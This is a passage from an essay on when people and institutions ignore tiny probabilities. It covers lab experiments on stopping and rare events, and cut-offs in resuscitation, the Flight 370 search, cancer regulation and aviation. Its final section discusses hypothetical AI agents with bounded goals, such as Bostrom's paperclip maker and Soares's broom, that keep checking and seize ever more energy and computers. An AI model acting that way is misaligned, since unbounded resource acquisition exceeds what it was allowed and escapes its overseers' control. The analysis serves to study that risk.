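Razdan's rule also lets the least reliable reasoners ignore the largest risks. Someone whose judgement fails catastrophically once in 1,000 decisions could disregard a 1 in 2,000 risk of a fatal accident. Razdan replies that most grave risks are far more likely than a realistic machine's failure, and that specialists can analyse the others with a different threshold. This reply may hold for a very reliable machine, but it doesn't help the unreliable person.

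A group of machines could use a lower threshold than a single machine. If three machines fail independently, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. But copies of the same software usually have the same faults, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

### What each answer predicts

These explanations can all lead a person to turn down the same long shot, but they predict different reactions when the circumstances change.

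| Explanation | Thinking becomes free | Someone states the probability | The stakes rise | The choice keeps coming up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Counts the chance in full | Counts it if the rest of the calculation is easy | Thinks harder and ignores less | Works out the answer once and reuses it |
| Fixed threshold (Monton) | No change | Ignores it if it is below the threshold | No change | No change, unless the person judges the choices together |
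| Lifetime threshold (Sotala) | No change | Ignores it if it is unlikely to come up in a lifetime | No change | Counts it if there are enough occasions |
| Bounded utility | No change | Counts it in full | Counts for more, up to the maximum | Counts for more, up to the maximum |
| Risk aversion (Buchak) | No change | Gives less weight to a chance of gain and more to a chance of harm | Counts for more | Chooses more like a maximiser if the person judges the choices together |
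| Coarse evidence (Rethink Priorities) | No change, unless thinking makes the evidence more precise | Counts it if the source is trustworthy | May act on a higher probability from the range | Learns from the results and narrows the range |
| Reasoning failure (Razdan) | Lowers the threshold if extra checks improve reliability | Ignores it if it is below the threshold | No change | No change, unless the agent judges the choices together |

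Someone who starts to take a tiny chance seriously after hearing its probability may have ignored it earlier to save effort or because they lacked evidence. To find out which, an experimenter could give people plenty of time and help with the reasoning but no new information. If they still ignore the chance, saving effort was probably not the reason.

Habits make everyday behaviour harder to interpret. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that a driver who wears a seat belt on a single journey may be following a general commitment to reduce a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, without weighing the risk of that journey. If so, wearing the belt shows little about how the driver would treat a one-in-a-million chance that arose only once.

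## Laboratory experiments on when people stop and which small chances they ignore

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds, the prize and the price of another look, and so can work out when an ideal chooser would stop. Finding out why people stop earlier or later than that is harder. Usually the experimenter changes one thing, such as how much practice people get or whether they know the odds, and sees whether people's choices change.

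### Choosing the best of a series

Many of these experiments use the secretary problem. An employer interviews applicants one at a time, in random order, and must hire or reject each on the spot. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best applicant. If there are many applicants and the employer can only rank each against the earlier ones, the best rule is to reject the first 37 per cent and then hire the next applicant who beats everyone so far. This rule succeeds about 37 per cent of the time.

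Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, gave people this task with 40 or 80 applicants. Most stopped too early, and they did not improve with practice.

Stopping early doesn't lower the chance of hiring the best applicant by much, though. With 100 applicants, an employer who rejects only the first 20 still hires the best one about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent under the best rule, and holds about 52 interviews on average instead of 74. A participant who finds the interviews tedious may be right to give up five percentage points to avoid 22 of them. We can't tell from the experiment whether a participant did this or misjudged the odds. The all-or-nothing prize doesn't seem to explain the early stopping. In the two experiments in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*, people earned more for better applicants,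 even if they missed the best one, and still stopped too early.

Practice helps much more when people see actual values instead of ranks. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which players opened boxes of money and tried to stop at the fullest one. Each player had either 7 or 15 boxes. The amounts came from the same distribution in every game, but players knew nothing about it at first. The 6,537 players were unpaid volunteers, and they played 48,336 games.

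A player who knew the distribution could win at most 62 per cent of the games with 7 boxes and 60 per cent of those with 15. In their first game, people did worse than the best rule that uses only ranks, which wins 41 and 39 per cent respectively. They stopped at about a quarter of the amounts they should have passed over and at no more than three-quarters of those they should have taken. They did better than the rule by about their second game and soon came within 5 to 10 percentage points of the maximum. People who played at least seven games improved in much the same way, so the improvement wasn't just a result of weaker players leaving.

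The players improved even though the results often misled them. Players who searched too long in the first game but happened to win were more likely to search too long in the second. By the fifth game, Goldstein and colleagues found no significant effect of this early luck.

Practice removed most of the error, so most of it must have come from players not knowing the distribution or how to use it, and little from their preferences. The players weren't paid, so their only reward was the satisfaction of winning. About half left before a fifth game.

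People also seem to simplify how they lower their standards as options run out. The ideal standard falls slowly at first and then steeply. A player should accept only an amount in the top 12 per cent of the distribution with seven boxes left, the top 31 per cent with three left, and the top half with two left. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, found that a standard that falls in a straight line predicts people's choices better than existing models. A straight line is easier to follow than the ideal curve, which suggests that people are saving effort.

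Most people stay too long at a source of reward that is running out, so people have no general tendency to stop too soon. In the foraging task in *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour* (2025), the best time to leave ranged from 2.05 seconds, for a poor source that declined fast, to 7.5 seconds, for a rich one that declined slowly. The 317 participants stayed longer at better sources, but most stayed too long at all of them and lost a substantial part of their possible reward.

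### Buying evidence before a choice

In another common design, people pay for pieces of evidence before they choose between two answers. Fifić and Buckmann (2013), in *Stopping Rule Selection (SRS) Theory Applied to Deferred Decision Making*, describe a patient who asks one doctor after another whether to have a risky treatment. The patient could stop in several ways:

- when the opinions on one side outnumber those on the other by a set number, such as three;
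- after a set number of opinions, such as five, and follow the majority;
- after a run of agreement, such as three identical opinions in a row.

If every doctor is equally reliable, the first rule has the same form as Wald's optimal test. The other two are easier to follow, because the patient can ignore part of the evidence or choose the number of doctors in advance.

For this paper, Fifić and Buckmann reanalysed older experiments, including one Gordon Pitz published in 1968. When each piece of evidence was right 60 per cent of the time, people who stopped with a lead of four for one answer had bought 7.1 pieces on average, where the optimal model predicts 13.4. Those who stopped with a lead of one had bought 4.4 pieces, where the model predicts one. People seem to have demanded a strong lead at first and settled for a weaker one as the evidence accumulated.

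Some participants even paid for evidence and then stopped when it was exactly tied, which left them as unsure as when they began. That makes no sense under the first rule, but it can if they had planned to buy four pieces of evidence and got two on each side.

Fifić and Buckmann propose that people have a set of simple stopping rules, pick several at once according to the time and effort available, and stop as soon as any of them is satisfied. Their model explains 93 to 100 per cent of the variation in Pitz's averages, but the close fit is less impressive because the model has six adjustable parameters and there were only 15 averages to match.

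In a later test with product recommendations, Fifić and Buckmann found that the model explained 73 to 91 per cent of the variation in people's choices under time pressure, but only 46 to 81 per cent when the evidence was free. This difference is consistent with people using simple rules to save effort, since they should rely on those rules less when they have less need to save it. But a poor fit doesn't show how people were choosing instead.

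Accepting weaker evidence as time passes can also be the best policy. In the mathematical models, an agent whose simulations keep cancelling out should simulate again, because it knows how informative the next one will be, which people often don't know. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* explains a 2017 analysis by Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues, in which someone earns rewards by answering as many questions correctly as possible in a limited time. Some of the questions are hopeless. The longer the evidence stays balanced, the likelier it is that the current question is one of them, so the person should accept weaker and weaker evidence. In one example, someone still undecided after about 40 samples should guess and move on.

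Bhui (2019) compared models of how people decide when they have thought enough. For most participants, a standard that fell over time fitted better than a constant one. Both kinds of model predicted average accuracy and response time well, but only the falling standard explained why very long deliberations were so rare.

Practice also changes how much evidence people demand. In *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, participants were at first too careful to earn the most they could per minute. After about ten blocks of trials, their level of caution was close to the best one and stayed there. As in the box game, the early error seems to come mostly from inexperience.

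Other differences last longer and may have more to do with values. In the task used in *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, people uncover up to 25 squares to judge which of two colours is in the majority. Thirteen squares of one colour make the answer certain, but most people stop sooner. More compulsive people wait until one colour has a larger lead and uncover more squares. *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* links the same habit in young patients to better performance. People with this habit may mind errors more, or be less bothered by the effort of looking. Either would be a difference in what they want, which doesn't mean that they reason badly.

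### Choosing a stopping rule in advance

In *An Experimental Analysis of the Prize–Probability Tradeoff in Stopping Problems*, Antler and Arad had 114 students at Tel Aviv University choose in advance when to stop a gamble. A computer then carried out their choices, so that a recent loss could not influence when they stopped. Each round of the gamble won or lost one shekel. The chance of winning a round was 18/37 in half of the 36 problems, the same as for a bet on red in European roulette, and 19/37 in the other half.

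The table shows the five options in one of the unfavourable problems. The average results follow from the odds.

| Stop after losing | Stop after gaining | Chance of ending with a gain | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 42% | −6.6 |
| 16 | 12 | 39% | −5.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 34% | −3.8 |
| 8 | 12 | 28% | −2.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 18% | −1.2 |

Someone who wants the most money on average should stop after losing 4, because every extra round loses a little. But most students preferred a high chance of a gain. In the unfavourable problems, students chose rules that risked a larger loss for a smaller gain 66 per cent of the time, and rules with a larger gain than loss 25 per cent of the time. The first kind was more popular than the second in 34 of the 36 problems, and so in at least four of the six built like the one in the table.

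These figures come from 67 students who saw only the stopping points. The other 47 also saw the chance of ending with a gain or a loss under each rule, and they had the same preference, by 62 per cent to 28. So ignorance of the probabilities doesn't explain the preference for likely gains. The students may dislike ending with a loss, or they may habitually choose the rule that is more likely to win without multiplying the chances by the amounts.

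Antler and Arad favour the second explanation for many of the students. In their model, a person first decides whether a likely gain or a large one matters more, then picks a moderate or extreme rule of that kind without looking closely at the numbers. Among students who did not see the probabilities, the model predicted choices at least as well as every standard theory for 69 per cent. Cumulative prospect theory, the best of the standard theories, did so for 33 per cent (some students are counted in both figures). Among students who saw the probabilities, the figures were 51 and 55 per cent. Knowing the odds apparently led more people to weigh the details. However, the model was made to fit this experiment and might do worse with other sets of rules.

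The students also estimated the chance of gaining 100 shekels before losing 25 in the unfavourable gamble, and more accurate estimates earned more money. The correct answer is about 0.3 per cent. Students who had seen no probabilities guessed 17.4 per cent on average, over 50 times too high, and those who had already seen the probabilities for dozens of other rules guessed 12.3 per cent. About 87 per cent of the students who had seen no probabilities correctly judged that larger targets were no easier to reach, so they understood the direction of the effect but badly underestimated its size.

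This mistake in reasoning leads a gambler to give a tiny chance too much weight. The gambler will keep chasing a big win because it seems fairly likely, and may have no special fondness for long shots.

### Missing targets that are rarely there

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are usually absent. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

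Wolfe and colleagues explain this partly by a quitting threshold, the amount of searching after which a person gives up and reports no target. People lower it after correctly reporting an empty image and raise it after a miss. When targets are rare, nearly every quick "no" is correct, so the threshold keeps falling until people give up in less time than they typically need to find a target. In a later experiment, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert found that people also become less willing to call a suspicious object a target.

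Giving up quickly may be rational. When 1 per cent of images contain a target, missing 30 per cent of the targets means 3 misses in every 1,000 images, compared with 35 when half of the images contain a target and people miss 7 per cent. Someone who minds all errors equally and wants to finish sooner has good reason to speed up. Giving up quickly is a serious mistake only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm or a few more seconds of looking, as it is with a bomb or a tumour.

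In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people more careful when searching simulated baggage images. Most failed, but interrupting the search with short bursts of practice worked. In these bursts, targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. Because the practice didn't change the consequences of a miss, its success is evidence against a fixed preference for quitting early.

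Some misses happen only because people press the wrong button. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found, also in 2007, that people missed far fewer rare targets in simple images if they could take back their last answer. They had pressed "no" hundreds of times, and pressed it again just as they noticed the target. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that letting people take back answers did not solve the problem in more complicated images, like those of baggage.

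The effect also appears among experts. Over nine months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a breast-screening practice, and radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

Finding one thing can also make people stop looking for another. A parent who finds a lost ring under the cot, for example, may miss the loose battery beside it. *Satisfaction of search* tested this effect with images that each contained up to two targets, which people searched for an average of 12.9 seconds. It compared how long people searched before missing a faint target when it was alone in the image and when they had already found a more obvious one. It found evidence that people stopped searching too early once they had found something.

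In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches* (2025), participants who knew that a target was present rarely abandoned their search, even though they could move on to another worth just as much.

### Small chances on paper and in experience

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that people either ignore or overweight very unlikely events. The answers to their own questions mostly showed overweighting. Of 72 people, 72 per cent preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, although the two have the same expected value. When the amounts were losses, 83 per cent preferred to lose 5 for certain. People buy lottery tickets because of the first preference and insurance because of the second. The choices were hypothetical, and they don't show whether people misunderstood the odds or enjoyed the hope of winning and disliked the worry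 of losing.

Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) found both reactions in one experiment. They asked people to bid real money for insurance against a loss of known probability. When that probability was 1 in 100, many people bid nothing or almost nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, so the average bid would describe hardly anyone. Lack of evidence can't explain the split, since everyone had the same information. Some of those who bid little or nothing may ignore any risk below a threshold higher than 1 in 100, or may have decided that such a small risk wasn't worth thinking about. We can't tell which from a single bid.

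Later work casts doubt on the idea that people generally neglect small risks described to them. Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout (2009) held the expected loss and the relative price of insurance constant while varying the probability, and found that people bought more insurance against the less likely losses. They suggest that low probability is not the reason people fail to insure against real disasters.

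People seem to neglect small chances when they learn about them from experience. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev (2004) gave 100 students the same gambles. Half of the students read the probabilities. The others pressed buttons to draw outcomes from each option, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted.

| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after drawing samples |
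|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| A 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

The students who drew samples were less hopeful about the rare win and less afraid of the rare loss. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. Much of it arises because people stop sampling too soon. The typical student drew about 15 times, or roughly seven times from each option, and seven draws miss a 10 per cent event almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Someone who has never seen the loss of 32 doesn't know it is possible, so they aren't giving a known risk too little weight.

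In 2009, Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart tested this explanation by making sure that everyone's sample contained the rare event as often as its probability predicted. The gap shrank but did not disappear, even though people could report fairly accurately how often the event had occurred. So missing evidence is not the only reason people give less weight to rare events they have experienced. Another reason may be that they rely on their most recent draws.

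All of these chances are far larger than one in a million. A participant who drew once a second without a break would need about eight days for an even chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event. Participants in a laboratory can read about such a chance but can't learn it from experience, and experimenters can't attach a loss to it that resembles a real catastrophe.

### Overweighting from too few imagined outcomes

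Limited reasoning can make people overlook tiny chances, as with the agent that imagines only 100 scenarios. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu (2018) showed that it can also make people exaggerate them. In their model, utility-weighted sampling, a person with time to imagine only a few outcomes concentrates on the ones that matter most.

In a simplified version, the person imagines outcome o with a probability proportional to p(o) × |u(o) − ū|, where p(o) is its real probability, u(o) is its value and ū is the gamble's average value. To correct for imagining some outcomes too often, the person weights each imagined outcome by its real probability divided by the probability of imagining it, then takes the weighted average.

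If value is proportional to money, Kahneman and Tversky's 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 is worth 5 on average. The formula gives 0.001 × 4,995 = 4.995 for winning and 0.999 × 5 = 4.995 for not winning. These are equal, so the person imagines winning half the time.

The correction works only if both a win and a loss come to mind. A person who imagines two outcomes gets one of each half the time, and correctly values the gamble at 5. A quarter of the time both are losses, and the estimate is 0. In the remaining quarter both are wins, and with no loss to weigh them against, the estimate is 5,000. The average estimate is about 1,250. It falls to about 11 with ten imagined outcomes, and approaches 5 with many more.

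Lieder and colleagues argue that this is a sensible use of limited time, because ignoring extreme outcomes would sometimes lead to disastrous choices. They show that the model reproduces several known biases, including people's tendency to overestimate how often extreme events happen. But the person needs a rough idea of the gamble's average value before starting to estimate it, which is a small version of the regress of deciding how to decide.

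If the model is right, a person who pays far too much for insurance may have ordinary values but too little time to think. More time should then lower the price that person will pay, whereas someone who is buying peace of mind should go on paying. The model also helps explain why description and experience have opposite effects. A person who reads about a rare disaster can picture it at any time, but one who only draws samples sees it only as often as it happens, and may stop before seeing it at all.

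## Cut-offs used in medicine, engineering and regulation

Laboratories can't expose people to a real one-in-a-million danger, but ambulance services, search authorities and safety regulators regularly have to decide what to do about remote chances, and many have written down when they stop. Their documents show which cut-offs people can apply and defend. They seldom fully explain the choice of figure, though, and a figure that has been used for a long time may still be wrong.

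### Ending resuscitation

When someone's heart stops outside hospital and an ambulance crew can't restart it, the crew must either stop or drive to hospital while continuing CPR. Under the American Heart Association's *BLS/Universal Termination of Resuscitation Rules* (2025), the crew should consider stopping if three things are true:

- nobody from the ambulance service saw the arrest happen;
- the patient's circulation has not returned;
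- the defibrillator has not delivered a shock.

A crew can check these conditions in seconds without estimating the chance of survival, which researchers estimate separately by following up patients. The American Heart Association's *Part 9*, a chapter of its 2025 guidelines, cites a pooled analysis of 33,795 patients, mostly in North America. Among those who met the conditions for basic ambulance crews, 0.13 per cent survived to leave hospital, or about 1 in 770. A stricter rule for more highly trained crews also requires that no bystander saw the arrest or gave CPR. Among the patients who met it, 0.01 per cent survived, which happens to match Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

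*Termination of Resuscitation Rules and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Smyth, Gunson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies of the same three conditions in services with more highly trained crews and found a less reassuring result. The table shows its estimate for 1,000 resuscitation attempts in a place where 8 per cent of patients could survive.

| | Patients who would die anyway | Patients who could survive |
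|---|---|---|
| Crew stops | 574 | 10 |
| Crew continues | 346 | 70 |

The ten patients who die because the crew stops account for 1 per cent of all attempts, 1.7 per cent of the patients on whom the crew stops, and 12.5 per cent of the 80 who could have lived.

This makes the debate over an acceptable figure harder to follow. Some researchers put the limit for futile treatment at 1 per cent, and conclude that a rule is good enough if its specificity is 99 per cent. Under such a rule, crews continue with 99 of every 100 patients who could survive, so in the table they would lose about one survivor instead of ten. The European Resuscitation Council has argued that even a success rate below 1 per cent justifies an attempt.

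How long the crew has been trying before it applies the rule also matters. According to the American Heart Association, crews who applied it after six minutes would have stopped treating 2.1 per cent of eventual survivors. Waiting until about 15 minutes brought this below 1 per cent and still halved the number of journeys to hospital.

Survival among patients who meet the three conditions also varies from place to place. In the Korean districts covered by *Modification of termination of resuscitation rule with compression time interval*, it was about 1.6 per cent, roughly twelve times the North American figure. The same rule leads to more avoidable deaths as treatment improves. Smyth and colleagues calculate that if survival in England rose from 8 to 12 per cent, following the rule would result in another 170 deaths a year among patients who could have survived.

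For these reasons, Greif, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science*, recommend that ambulance services test a rule on their own patients before adopting it, and again as survival rates change. They advise against using any such rule for children. They accept that crews following a rule will stop resuscitating some adults who would have survived, but expect a shared rule to prevent some crews from giving up too early.

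Much of the evidence is flawed because, if crews in a study already stop when patients meet the conditions, those patients die whether or not they could have lived, and the rule looks more accurate than it is. A Canadian trial described by Smyth and colleagues partly avoids this problem. The conditions for stopping applied to 586 patients, but crews overrode the written cut-off for about a third of them, taking 198 to hospital, and none of the 198 survived. That is encouraging, although 198 deaths in a row could easily occur with a true survival rate of 1 per cent.

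Continuing also puts ambulance crews at risk of a crash on the way and leaves emergency departments with less time for other patients. A Singapore study summarised by Greif and colleagues estimated that stopping on every eligible patient would cause 31 extra deaths per 10,000 patients and save about $400,000 for each year of healthy life lost. The UK's usual limit for a new treatment is £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy year gained. A health service could therefore fully count the small chance of survival and still stop, because the money would save more life elsewhere.

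### A hundred failures in a row

In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors could call a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. In *Medical Futility* (1993, online 2009), Jecker and Schneiderman explain that doctors were increasingly trying treatments with no realistic hope of success. They blame this on the attraction of new technology, a misplaced fear of lawsuits, and the fact that a doctor can "never say never".

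Even after 100 failures in a row, a treatment may still work for a few patients. If it works with probability p, and cases are independent, it fails 100 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^100. This equals 5 per cent when p is 2.95 per cent, so the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the success rate is close to 3 per cent. A treatment that helps one patient in 100 would fail 100 times in a row 37 per cent of the time.

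After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Doctors would need about 300 failures to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. A doctor who stops after 100 failures may therefore be giving up a chance thousands of times larger than the risks that regulators ignore.

Such a rule can still be reasonable. If CPR would break the ribs of 100 dying patients and save one, the other 99 would suffer without benefit. But how much suffering is justified to save one life depends on values, and a patient who hopes to live until a relative arrives may judge this differently from the doctor. Mistakes in the rule are also hard to discover, because once doctors stop offering the treatment, they no longer see whether it would have worked.

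### Suspending the search for Flight 370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. In July 2016 the governments of Australia, China and Malaysia agreed to suspend the underwater search once ships had covered 120,000 square kilometres of the Indian Ocean floor, unless credible new evidence pointed to a specific location. They suspended it on 17 January 2017, explaining in a joint statement that no new information had established where the aircraft was.

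The remaining chance wasn't tiny. A month earlier, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which led the search, had published a review by experts who were highly confident that the wreck lay outside the area already searched. They identified an adjoining area of 25,000 square kilometres as the most likely location. Finding the first area empty had made the adjoining one more likely, as with the desk drawers.

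The governments stopped because they had reached a limit they had set in advance, and they would extend it only for evidence that a map of probabilities couldn't provide. A limit like this is easy to apply and to explain to taxpayers. It also avoids repeated arguments about searching one more area, though it can end a search just when the next area looks most promising. In this case, the company Ocean Infinity searched the extra area in 2018, along with much more of the sea floor, and found nothing.

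In 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay the same company $70 million if it found the wreck in a new area of 15,000 square kilometres, and nothing if it didn't. The company therefore pays for a failed search, so it has to judge when the remaining chance is no longer worth the cost.

### Where one in a million came from

The best-known cut-off for harm is a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. It developed from a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute, who needed a definition of safety for animal tests of chemicals. They suggested that a risk of 1 in 100 million could count as "virtual safety", and said other arbitrary definitions could be used if conditions required.

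In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a cancer risk of one in 100 million as the limit for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in food. It raised the limit to one in a million in its 1977 rule because it had decided that the stricter figure restricted drugs without much benefit to public health. Other agencies later used one in a million for quite different hazards.

The limit for American workplaces has a similar history. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court said, by way of example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wasn't a "significant" risk, but that a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol fumes was. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, took one in a thousand as its guide. Decades of use show that officials can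 work with both figures and defend them in court, but neither began as a measurement of how much risk people should accept.

### How the tests differ

Adler argues that a perfectly rational policymaker would have no use for such cut-offs. The table lists some that US agencies used in 2007, taken from Adler's survey.

| Subject | Risk or event | Cut-off | What happens below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
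| Industrial air pollution | Lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person | 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator need not consider a stricter limit |
| Abandoned waste sites | Lifetime cancer risk to someone with the highest reasonable exposure | 1 in 1,000,000 | Nobody has to clean up the site |
| Workplace chemicals | Cancer risk from a whole working life of exposure | Well below 1 in 1,000 | OSHA does not regulate the chemical |
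| Nuclear reactors | Risk of prompt death in an accident, for an average person nearby | About 1 in 2,000,000 a year | The reactor meets the safety goal |
| Many levees | A flood higher than the design level | 1 in 100 a year | Engineers design as if it will not happen |
| Many buildings | An earthquake stronger than the design level | About 1 in 475 a year | Designers need not prevent collapse |

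These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and outcomes. Someone who lived for 70 years near a reactor whose risk was at the limit would have about a 35-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident there, which is 35 times the cut-off for air pollution. A homeowner has a 26 per cent chance of seeing a flood larger than the "100-year flood" during a 30-year mortgage, but most people survive such floods.

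Some tests don't specify a probability. For food additives that don't cause cancer, the FDA typically finds the largest dose with no observed harm in animals and divides it by 100. Toxicologists regard the result as giving "reasonable certainty" of safety, though a divisor of 200 or 500 would give more certainty.

How officials use a cut-off matters as much as its size. Some use it to decide whether a hazard deserves a full analysis, which can save effort. Others use it to approve a hazard outright, or to leave an unlikely outcome out of an analysis they are already doing. Only those who leave the outcome out treat its small probability as zero, as a discounting threshold requires.

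### Leaving events out of a nuclear waste assessment

The US government's rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, set an unusually explicit cut-off. The Department of Energy has to predict how much radiation could reach people, but it must leave out any event with less than one chance in 100 million of happening each year, however severe the consequences. It may also leave out more likely events if doing so would not significantly change the results.

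In its 2008 licence application, the department estimated the chance of molten rock breaking into the store at about 1.7 in 100 million a year. This was just above the cut-off, so the department had to work out the consequences. If the estimate had been half as large, the rules would have required the department to ignore the same event.

The threshold allows the department to finish its assessment, because people can think of improbable geological events without end. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first expressed it as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. After a court rejected that period in 2004, the EPA extended the assessment to a million years and kept the same annual probability. An event at the threshold therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of happening during the longer period, which many people would not call negligible.

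### Small risks to many people

Population size creates the same difficulty as time. If 300 million people each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from some chemical, about 300 of them will get cancer because of it, or about four a year over a 70-year lifetime. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's village of 100 people, each person's risk is a hundred times higher than the one-in-a-million cut-off, but probably nobody will die.

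Real totals are often lower than this multiplication suggests, because most agencies apply the cut-off to someone with unusually high exposure, and the average person's risk is smaller. Regulators also have reason to look at individual risk, since the neighbours of a waste site may have a fair complaint if they bear a much larger risk than everyone else. A regulator who cares about both fairness and the number of victims needs to check both the individual risk and the expected total.

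Nobody could find the 300 victims by counting cases, because about four in ten Americans develop cancer at some point, or 120 million in a population of 300 million. The regulator has to estimate the risk, often from studies of animals given much larger doses. A cut-off can therefore stay in use for decades without anyone learning how many people it has failed to protect.

### Equally small risks that people pay to reduce

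People also spend a lot of money and effort on risks as small as the ones regulators ignore. Gregory Lewis's essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of jet engines. An engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that a failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight. Even so, airlines use aircraft that can fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face. With roughly 40 million flights a year, a one-in-a-million risk on each would mean about 40 fatal crashes a year.

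Lewis also gives the example of crossing a road without looking, which he estimates carries about an 8-in-a-million risk of injury. Somebody who did this once a day for 80 years would have roughly a one-in-five chance of being hurt. He thinks asteroids large enough to kill everyone have at most a one-in-a-million chance of striking the Earth in a century. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. Asteroid programmes also look for smaller objects that hit more often, so their budgets don't show how much people would pay to prevent the largest impacts alone.

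Lewis's figures are rough, and he accepts that people may spend too much on some of these precautions. But he thinks this would be because the benefit is too small for the price, not because one in a million is too unlikely to count. The examples support him insofar as people's willingness to pay seems to depend on the number of people at risk, the harm and the cost of prevention, as well as the probability.

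Aviation regulators also have a cut-off, but they worked it out from the total risk. For large aircraft, each system failure that would cause a catastrophe should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. European guidance explains that older airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and that system failures caused about a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one serious accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

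This method accounts for the way small risks add up, but the number 100 is a guess, and the starting point is the safety record of older aircraft rather than a judgement about how much risk passengers should accept. Regulators also require engineers to design these systems so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

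## Why a limited goal does not by itself make an artificial agent stop

An artificial agent with a single goal may have nothing else to work on, unlike an aircraft engineer, who can move on to another part of the aircraft after making a failure rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

Nick Bostrom imagines an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It might not stop after counting to a million. According to John Danaher's 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thinks a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. If the goal were at least a million paperclips, the agent could keep making spares. If the goal is exactly a million, a spare would spoil the result, but the agent can still recount and build ever larger computers to rule out the possibility that it miscounted, misremembered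 or hallucinated.

The same thing happens with even simpler goals. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI gains nothing from a second pink car, but it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance. If using one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, can always improve the plan slightly, the AI will use all the energy it can reach.

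Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, gives the example of the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron. If the broom is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full and has nothing better to do, it will fetch more water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. The goal has a maximum value, but the broom can always try to make success a little more likely.

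### What a check costs

These agents never stop checking because checking has no downside that matters to them. Bostrom himself claims that the agent will keep testing as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, so even a small downside could be enough to make it stop.

Suppose success is worth 1,000,000 units to the paperclip agent, and the chance that something is wrong with the batch starts at 1 in 2. Each check, including any repairs, divides the remaining chance of error by ten.

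| Checks so far | Remaining chance of error | Expected gain from the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 450,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 450 |
| 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1 in 2 trillion | 0.00000045 |

The expected gain from another check never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by checking never stops. If each check lowers its utility by 1 unit, a millionth of the goal's value, the agent stops after six checks. The value of computation, discussed earlier for thoughts, applies to checks in the same way.

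A capable agent might find a way to reduce the cost of checking. If the cost falls a thousandfold, the agent stops after nine checks instead of six, which is little cause for concern. At the original cost, six checks cost 6 units and leave an expected loss of half a unit, so even perfect, free checking would save only 6.5 units. An agent that counted the full cost of a giant computer would therefore not build one to check its paperclips.

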